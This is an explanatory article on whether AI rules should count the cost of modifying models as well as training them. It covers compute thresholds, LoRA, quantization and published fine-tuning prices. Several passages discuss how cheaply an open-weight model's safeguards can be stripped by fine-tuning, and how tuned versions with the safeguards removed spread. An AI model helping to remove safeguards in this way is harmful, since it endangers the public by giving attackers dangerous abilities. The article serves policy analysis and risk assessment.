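# Should AI Governance Track the Cost of Modifying Models Rather Than Training Them?

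## What do AI rules measure today, and what would tracking modification mean?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep the development and use of AI safe. Most laws and proposals aimed at the most advanced models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. After a model is finished, its developer, a paying customer or a stranger who has downloaded it can train it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. The modified model may do things the original could not or would not do. Some researchers and legislators have therefore asked whether the rules should also track the cost of modification.

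### How developers make a model, and who can change it

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. The model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After this is repeated over trillions of pieces of text, the model can write, translate and code.

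The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on enormous, varied datasets, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples (radiological images, say), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use post-training to install safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training used to be a finishing step, but according to the report, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

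Who can train a model further depends on how its developer releases it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API). Some also sell fine-tuning through the API, where the customer uploads data and the company does the training on its own machines. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), under the usual terms the company keeps the weights and charges one fee based on the volume of data and another for using the tuned model.

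Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data, refuse the job or close the account. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it has none of these controls over people who have copies, and it cannot recall the copies.

### Counting training in FLOP

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's rating like the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations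 per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

For language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The six counts the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, as the rule predicts. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but they matter little when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

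A hypothetical base model, meaning an existing model that someone goes on to modify, will make later numbers easier to compare. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it would take some 33,000 A100s a week at their rated speed, and longer in practice, because real training never reaches that speed. Renting the chips for this run would cost about $4.4 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they called rather optimistic. Staff and earlier experiments would cost extra.

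### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Two training-compute thresholds dominate the law so far. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order, but California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same threshold, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025) explains. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The example model is below both thresholds, at 63% of the European one.

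Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. More compute generally yields a more capable model, which can do more damage if misused, though how closely risk follows compute is disputed. Developers can also estimate a large run's compute before it begins, so duties can apply before there is a model to release. Such runs are too expensive for universities and small firms, which keeps them out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million. They add that a cloud company can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the developer's data or designs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure, and training compute is relatively easy to measure. Heim and Koessler defend its use, but only as an initial filter, with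 tests of a model's abilities determining which precautions it needs.

### Where the worry about modification began

A filter of this kind applies around the time of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts it as a useful pre-screen, but not as a regime for governing what happens afterwards. Concern about what happens after training, and particularly about the cost of modifying a model, goes back to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), which observed that two lines of research were making fine-tuning accessible to more people. One reduces the computation or memory needed to reach a given level of ability. The other lets many people share the cost, for instance by training across slow connections between scattered machines or by combining models that different groups have tuned separately.

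Chan and colleagues' main argument concerns a small group that already wants to carry out an attack, for example with chemical weapons. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what the group hopes to gain, but it lowers the cost of the attack if a tuned model can coach the group past gaps in its knowledge. It also helps the states that try to stop such groups, though Chan and colleagues thought it would help them less. States struggle to trace an attack to its source and to reach culprits across a border, and better models do little for either problem. On balance, then, more groups are likely to find an attack worth attempting. Oversight is also harder when many people split the cost of tuning. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, money and experts, and it is hard to require this of a loose collective whose members may be anonymous.

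One reply is that pretraining is also getting cheaper, so dangerous abilities will spread whatever happens to fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues answered that if a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it will take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Societies could use those years to prepare.

The argument has limits, most of which Chan and colleagues stated themselves. They define risk as the product of hazard (how severe and how common the sources of harm are), exposure and vulnerability, but they deal only with hazard. Even on hazard, their confidence varied. They wrote in a workshop abstract that accessible fine-tuning "will likely increase hazard", but in the full paper's abstract they wrote only that it "may". They judged that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for their chemical example. They were also unsure whether an attacker could find the data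 to give a model an ability it lacked, although they expected that removing existing safeguards would be extremely cheap. They listed benefits too. Cheap fine-tuning lets volunteers adapt models to minority languages that a large developer would never support, and it lets academic laboratories do safety research. The 2023 paper's argument is based on reasoning about incentives, with very little measurement.

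Chan and colleagues also compared downloadable models with fine-tuning through a company's interface. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens of training data to tune one of its models, so price was hardly a barrier there either. But the company could filter the data, and customers could not choose or even see the training method. Chan and colleagues focused on downloadable models because users can train them however they like, without a company screening the data.

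### Three proposals under one name

The remedies in the 2023 paper were mostly technical, such as building models that resist tuning for harmful tasks. A legal remedy has to specify a quantity, and "tracking the cost of modification" can refer to three different ones.

The most modest proposal keeps the existing threshold and adds modification compute to the training total. This is easy to define because pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out. California's law already counts fine-tuning and other modifications this way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model to just under the threshold and then improve it substantially without crossing it. They recommended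 that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For the example model, 15% is about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would bring the total to 7.2 × 10^24, still short of the European threshold of 10^25. A modifier would have to add 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach that threshold, nearly 60% of the original training compute.

Heim and Koessler oppose adding fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining, so no such evidence supports a combined total. Fine-tuning also added little to the total in 2024, usually around 1% of pretraining compute. And because downstream modifiers (people and companies that modify someone else's model) tune the same model repeatedly, someone would have to redo the count for every version. The 1% figure is out of date for leading developers, who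 now get more of their improvements from post-training. It is still a reason to doubt that a cumulative total would catch outsiders, whose additions may be tiny.

Another proposal sets a separate threshold for modification spending, meaning the money or FLOP a modifier actually used. An early version in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the European Commission's guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier may take on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals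 connected with international agreements on AI, including one that would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6% of the example model's training compute. The highest of these thresholds is 300 times the lowest, but they serve very different purposes, from assigning paperwork to banning an activity.

The remaining proposal concerns the original model rather than the modifier. It would measure the minimum cost of a harmful modification, which is the least anyone would have to spend to give the model a specified dangerous ability or to remove its safeguards. The lower that figure, the riskier the model, provided the ability could do serious harm. A weak model may be of no use to an attacker even if its safeguards can be removed for very little money. Work on open-weight models already contains similar reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,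 2026) argues that developers should assess such a model by the abilities a well-resourced outsider could draw out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by its behaviour on the day of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends including malicious fine-tuning in worst-case assessments. It cites a finding that models differ in how well they resist such fine-tuning. Filtering biological hazards out of one model's pretraining data made it over ten times more resistant to learning them later than adding safeguards after training did.

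The minimum cost matters because only one person has to pay it. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A regulator cannot determine the minimum from what anyone has spent. If someone has made a model dangerous for $500, the minimum is at most $500, but a cleverer person might manage it for less.

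A threshold on modification compute and a measure of minimum modification cost can point in opposite directions. Suppose two people download the example model (the compute figures here are invented). One, at a health company, uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to teach it medicine in a dozen neglected languages. The other removes its safeguards using 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take a single A100 eleven days at its rated speed. A threshold at one third of the original training compute covers the medical project but not the removal, which falls below it by a factor of 7,000. Under the minimum-cost measure, the medical project does not count, while the cheap removal counts heavily against the original model if it has dangerous abilities to unlock. If someone then found a way to remove the safeguards with a tenth of the compute, the removal would fall even further below the threshold, but the original model's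 risk rating would get worse.

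## How do fine-tuning, adapters and quantization reduce the cost of changing a model?

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining because it uses far less text. The example model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, while a fine-tuning job might use ten million. The arithmetic per token is the same, about six operations for every parameter. But even a short job has to fit in memory, and for a large model that used to require a cluster. Adapters and quantization together can cut the memory needed by a factor of more than 25, but they cut the arithmetic by only about a third.

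### The memory bill for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, using the same cycle of prediction and correction as pretraining. The model makes its predictions in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The standard optimizer, Adam, also uses running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, which makes the adjustments steadier.

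All of these numbers take up memory on the GPUs, the chips that do the training. *ZeRO* (2019) arrived at a total of 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same accounting:

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, in 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weights, in 32 bits | 4 | 280 GB |
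| Adam's two running averages, in 32 bits | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The precise copy is needed because a single adjustment is often too small to survive rounding at 16 bits. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the example model needs 14 of them. Activations, the intermediate results that the program saves in the forward pass for use in the backward pass, take additional memory. Some recipes need less memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter.

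Running the model requires only the memory in the first row of the table. The other 14 bytes per parameter are used to update the weights, so someone who modifies a model but leaves most of its weights unchanged can avoid most of that memory use.

### Adapters: training a small addition

The best-known way to do this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning adds a correction to each matrix W, and the correction is as large as W itself. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful part of this correction is much simpler than its size suggests. LoRA therefore freezes W and trains only the product of two thin matrices:

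W′ = W + BA

If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and r columns, and A has r rows and N columns, where r is called the rank. The product of B and A is the same size as W, but it is built from only 2Nr trainable numbers. Each unit of rank lets the adapter detect one pattern in the layer's input (a row of A) and, in response, add one pattern to the layer's output (a column of B).

An 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix W has 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, A and B, with 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers in total, or 0.39% as many. Before training, A is random and B is all zeros, so their product BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the modifier can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs just as fast.

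If an adapter for the whole example model also has 0.39% of the model's parameters, or 273 million, these take 4.4 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights take another 140 GB, so the total is 144 GB plus activations, compared with 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found a similar but smaller saving on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters: memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. When they trained a rank-4 adapter on only some of the matrices, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would then take up 354 GB, including the base model they share, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

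### Quantization: storing weights in four bits

With LoRA, nearly all the memory still needed is for the frozen weights, which are stored at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, commonly four. A 4-bit code can represent at most 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to one of them. A scale factor adjusts those values to fit the weights being stored.

Nvidia's NVFP4 format, for example, stores each weight as a code for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or one of their negatives, and each block of 16 weights shares one scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, a scale of 0.02 maps it to 6. Another weight in the block, 0.054, becomes 2.7 when divided by the scale. The nearest available value is 3, so the computer later reads this weight as 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The blocks are small because one unusually large weight raises the scale for its whole block, and the other weights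 are then rounded to the few values near zero. Each scale takes up 8 bits, so the format needs about 4.5 bits per weight, or 39 GB for the example model.

Developers can apply this rounding to a finished model, which is why the procedure is known as post-training quantization. The plainest version needs no data and no training. More careful versions run a small set of sample texts through the model to find out which rounding errors matter. In one of them, GPTQ, the program rounds a matrix one column at a time and after each column shifts the columns still to come, so that they cancel part of the error in the layer's output. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Replay the Curvature*, improved how GPTQ picks the scales in NVFP4. Across seven benchmarks, their 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters kept 100.84% of the 16-bit model's score, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters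 kept 99.35%. (The excess over 100% is presumably chance.)

Where rounding reduces accuracy too much, developers can train the 4-bit model to imitate the original. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) evaluates this method, but describes the accuracy of very large models as decent without it. Quantization therefore usually adds little or no training compute, even though it alters every weight.

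QLoRA, a 2023 method from Dettmers and colleagues, combines quantization with adapters by storing the frozen base model in 4 bits and training 16-bit adapters on top. The error signal passes back through the 4-bit weights, but training updates only the adapters. Since trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, Dettmers and colleagues designed a 4-bit format with more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie. They also quantized the scale factors, which reduced the storage these need from 0.5 bits per weight to about 0.13.

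At 4 bits per weight, the example model takes up 35 GB, or 36 GB with the scales. The adapter brings the total to about 40 GB, which leaves half of a single H100 for activations. Dettmers and colleagues reported the same kind of reduction for their 65-billion-parameter model, from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, and tuned it into a chatbot in 24 hours on one GPU. In their tests, QLoRA performed as well as 16-bit fine-tuning, although they compared it directly with full fine-tuning only on much smaller models. The chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on one benchmark scored by GPT-4, but Dettmers and colleagues warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy.

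### Why the arithmetic shrinks so little

QLoRA's 4-bit weights save storage only. Each time the program needs a matrix, it converts the weights back to 16 bits and multiplies as usual. LoRA does save some arithmetic, and in September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* worked out how much. The calculation follows one token through one N × N matrix and counts multiply-adds, each of which is two operations:

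- The forward pass multiplies the input by W, which takes N² multiply-adds.
- The backward pass takes another N² to carry the error signal to the layer below.
- Full fine-tuning takes a further N² to compute the gradients of W itself.

LoRA leaves out the last step because W will not change. The first two remain, since an adapter in an early layer can only learn from an error signal that has come back through all the frozen matrices after it. The adapter's own matrices add 6Nr. LoRA's share of the full cost is therefore

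(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = ⅔ + 2r/N

For the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and rank 16, this comes to 67.1%, so LoRA needs about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Hu and colleagues had observed a slightly smaller gain in practice. On GPT-3, each chip processed 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which cuts training time by about a quarter.

Modifiers who are short of memory often lose this saving in computation. To free memory, they can have the program discard most activations during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Dettmers and colleagues found that this reduced one large use of memory from 567 MB to 18 MB per sequence for a 7-billion-parameter model. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which brings the total back to about six operations per parameter per token. The usual formula for training compute is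 therefore a sensible upper estimate for adapters too.

### When an adapter is enough

These savings would matter less if adapters learned less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two by training Llama and Qwen models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each so that a badly chosen rate would not skew the results. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Adapters also did worse when they were attached only to the model's attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, and in some cases when each training step used a very large batch of examples.

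A rough calculation shows where capacity runs out. The Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits of information per parameter, and it estimates that typical text holds about one bit per token that a model cannot already predict. The example adapter, with 273 million parameters, could then hold about 550 million bits. Ten million tokens contain about 10 million bits, so it has fifty times the room it needs. Twenty billion tokens would overfill it by a factor of nearly 40. (This is the cost of memorising the text outright, and learning its general lessons should take less.)

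The calculation fits the results of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. In one test, which continued pretraining on about 20 billion tokens, adapters of the usual low ranks performed worse than full fine-tuning. Cheap tuning therefore works best when the model already has most of what the task requires. Adding a large body of new knowledge takes a bigger adapter or full fine-tuning and, above all, many more tokens.

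Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from every token of an example answer, whereas in the common form of reinforcement learning it receives a single reward for a whole answer it has written, which the Lab counts as roughly one bit. One of the Lab's experiments used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for the experiment's 8-billion-parameter model already has 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar result for reinforcement learning from human preferences, where LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

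*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters on base models to copy versions of those models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% of the base model's parameters matched the copied models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. This shows that an adapter this small can hold what a model learns through reinforcement learning, though copying a finished model is easier than learning from rewards alone.

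### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update nearly as small as it can be. Ordinary LoRA needs at least one row and one column for every matrix it adapts, which adds up to millions of numbers. Their variant, TinyLoRA, builds its corrections from the main directions already in each frozen matrix, mixed by fixed random numbers. Training sets only a few multipliers, which many matrices can share.

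Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers the same way raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, which agrees with the Lab's argument about capacity.

Part of this jump may come from the model learning to put its answers in the right format, which training a few numbers could plausibly achieve. The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in these results but 88.2% in a second set, which takes its score from another team's evaluation. Harder tests give firmer evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers (26 bytes) and 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

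Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether 26 bytes could unlock an ability in another field, such as biology. Within the Qwen family, though, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach the results of full fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues expect that trend to continue.

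The size of an update is a poor guide to how much computing it took to train. In the GSM8K training, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each, producing 90,000 answers. If these averaged 300 tokens (an assumption), generating them and training on them took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training an adapter with a million parameters would have taken about the same. TinyLoRA also doesn't save much memory over LoRA, because LoRA adapters already used little. In one of Dettmers and colleagues' examples, the 4-bit base model occupied 5,048 MB and the adapter's parameters 26 MB.

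### Arithmetic in four bits

Newer chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, without converting them to 16 bits. According to *Quantization-Aware Distillation*, this is two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and uses half the memory. But training depends on many small adjustments, which can be lost in such coarse rounding.

Early results for fine-tuning in NVFP4 are good. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning in NVFP4 matched 16-bit accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy is harder to keep in pretraining. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters with up to a trillion tokens, and found that some layers have to stay at higher precision for the model to recover its accuracy, which gives up some of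 the speed.

Four-bit arithmetic shortens a run without lowering its FLOP count, because a 4-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just like a 16-bit one. The run's cost falls by less than its time, because chips that support 4-bit arithmetic cost more to rent. In late November 2026, a B200, which supports it, rented for $9.52 an hour, while the older H100, which doesn't, rented for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

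### The price of ten million tokens

Suppose a modifier tunes the example model on 10 million tokens, or 10,000 examples of a thousand tokens each. This is a realistic size for a fine-tuning set. Dettmers and colleagues got a better chatbot from 9,000 well-chosen examples than from 450,000 taken from another collection. By the usual formula, the run takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

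That is less than a millionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model. In practice, an H100 might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. It would finish in 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours, and renting it at $2.95 an hour would cost about $8.60. Other measures of the rental price give similar results. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. The run would cost about $8 at the lower price and just over $10 at the higher one. With LoRA and no recomputation of activations, it would take about two hours and cost less than $6.

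Full fine-tuning would use nearly the same number of GPU-hours as QLoRA, so in principle it would cost about the same. But someone modifying the model would have to rent at least 14 GPUs at once, and probably 16, since data-centre servers usually hold eight. Each GPU would run for 11 minutes, and setting them up could well take longer than the training. QLoRA needs only one rented GPU, so it affects how many people can do the work much more than it affects the price per run.

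The $8.60 covers only the chips. A modifier also has to find or write the examples and test the result, and may need several attempts to get the settings right, though ten attempts at this size would still cost under $100. The cost is low even though chip rents have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If rents doubled, the run would still cost less than $20.

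The thresholds proposed for modifications are far above this scale. A ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP would still allow a modifier to use as much compute as nearly 24,000 such runs. To reach the European threshold of a third of the original training compute, a modifier would have to tune the example model on five trillion tokens, equivalent to 500,000 such runs.

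## How much do useful modifications cost, and is the price still falling?

Renting the chips to tune the example model on ten million tokens costs about $8.60, but the tuned model won't necessarily be better at anything. Since 2023, several teams have published what they paid for a modification and how much it improved their model. By November 2026, renting enough chips to make a model much better at mathematics cost less than $25. But that price excludes many other costs, and post-training appears to account for a growing share of spending by developers of advanced models.

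### Published prices

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported teaching Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600. They used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Their teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, generated 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, using 175 human-written pairs as examples. Training took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student researchers preferred the new model's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times, though they acknowledged that the test was limited.

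In January 2025, a Berkeley group called NovaSky tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, into a reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers. The group used 17,000 worked solutions, most of them from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model of the same size. The final run took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450, according to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*. Later that month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported tuning the same Qwen model on just 1,000 solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. That run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. It would cost about $21 at the $2.95 an hour quoted earlier, which fits the estimate of a few tens of dollars in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

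Other teams used reinforcement learning, with a program to check the answers. DeepSeek made R1 this way from its V3 model, and in September 2025 it published the price, which was $294,000 (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for $9. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, November 2026) reported training a 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71 on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and a 27-billion-parameter model for $23.53 on four of them.

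All of the reasoning models have scores on the 2024 AIME exam, which has 30 problems. (R1's comes from Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison.)

| Date | Base model | Chip cost | AIME 2024 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | $450 | 16.7% → 43.3% | NovaSky |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about $21 | 26.7% → 50.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| January 2025 (price published in September) | DeepSeek V3 | $294,000 | 79.8% afterwards | Scientific American |
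| April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | $9 | 23.3% → 43.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | $4.71 | 10.8% → 23.9% | Chung and Du |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | $23.53 | 25.8% → 51.1% | Chung and Du |

The gains are large, but the scores are too rough for fine comparisons. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the first two teams, who started from the same model, got starting scores three problems apart. Test conditions also differed. Chung and Du cut off every answer at 3,000 tokens, while s1 reached 56.7% when a program made it keep thinking for longer, which adds to the cost of each answer and not to the cost of training. And nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. (NovaSky's model also improved at coding, from 40.8% to 56.8% on problems of medium difficulty.)

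### What the prices exclude

Every price in the table excludes the base model. DeepSeek puts V3's cost at $5.576 million, which *Olmo 3* (2025) cites as an example of developers reporting costs by converting GPU-hours into dollars. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* argues that this figure covers only the chips for the pretraining run, and that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

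It is fair to leave out the base model when counting what a modifier spends, because anyone can download V3 for free, but doing so hides where the ability came from. Wang and colleagues started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so their $9 paid for only the last step of a process that had cost millions.

The prices also cover little besides the successful run. Of the $9, $8 paid for training up to the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and $1 for testing it. To find that checkpoint, Wang and colleagues had to train for longer and test the others too, which brought the cost to $31. All their experiments cost $526. NovaSky first tried smaller models, with modest results, and one early mixture of training data lowered the AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two reasoning models for Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours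 of reinforcement learning in the runs that worked and another 775 in failed attempts.

Large developers search for good settings more systematically. In one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, the Allen Institute for AI tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the four runs would cost about $74,000, and three of them served only to find the best learning rate.

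Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) reported the full cost of the computing for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. They rented 109 GPU-hours for $88.60, including pilots, follow-up experiments and time spent on downloads. The main experiment, with 108 training runs, took 45 of those hours. The extra experiments changed the conclusion. Full fine-tuning was two to three percentage points more accurate with conventional settings, but on one of the two types of model tested, that gap closed once they had searched equally hard for each method's best learning rate.

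Even this bill excludes salaries, which are probably the largest cost. Alpaca took a little under two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), and one researcher's pay for that time would be many times $600.

### The price of a teacher's answers

Alpaca's training examples cost about five times as much as the training itself, though still less than a cent each. (OpenAI's terms also barred customers from using the examples to develop competing models.) Harder examples are now cheap too. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports a cost of 1.5 cents per conversation in which a model uses software tools over several turns, including rejected attempts, or $75 for 5,000 conversations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs $0.60 per million output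 tokens, generated the conversations. Another project used GPT-4 at $8 per million, a price at which the same 5,000 conversations would have cost about $1,000.

Choosing good examples can cost more than training on them. To get their 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,000 questions and had two Qwen models attempt them. They discarded most questions that either Qwen model could solve, then picked from the rest across many subjects, favouring long solutions. Training on the chosen examples gave an AIME score of 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 picked at random. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is not a clear improvement, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven. The $21 training cost excludes Gemini's 59,000 answers, which would have cost nearly $900 at 1.5 cents each.

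The next modifier doesn't have to pay for this work, because Muennighoff and colleagues published their examples. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) likewise treats training data as a one-time cost. Its researchers trained over 40,000 small adapters and, for one task, generated about 200 million tokens of data that they could reuse across models. Once someone publishes good data, the minimum cost of the same modification falls for everyone else, and no one can tell from later modifiers' spending what the data cost.

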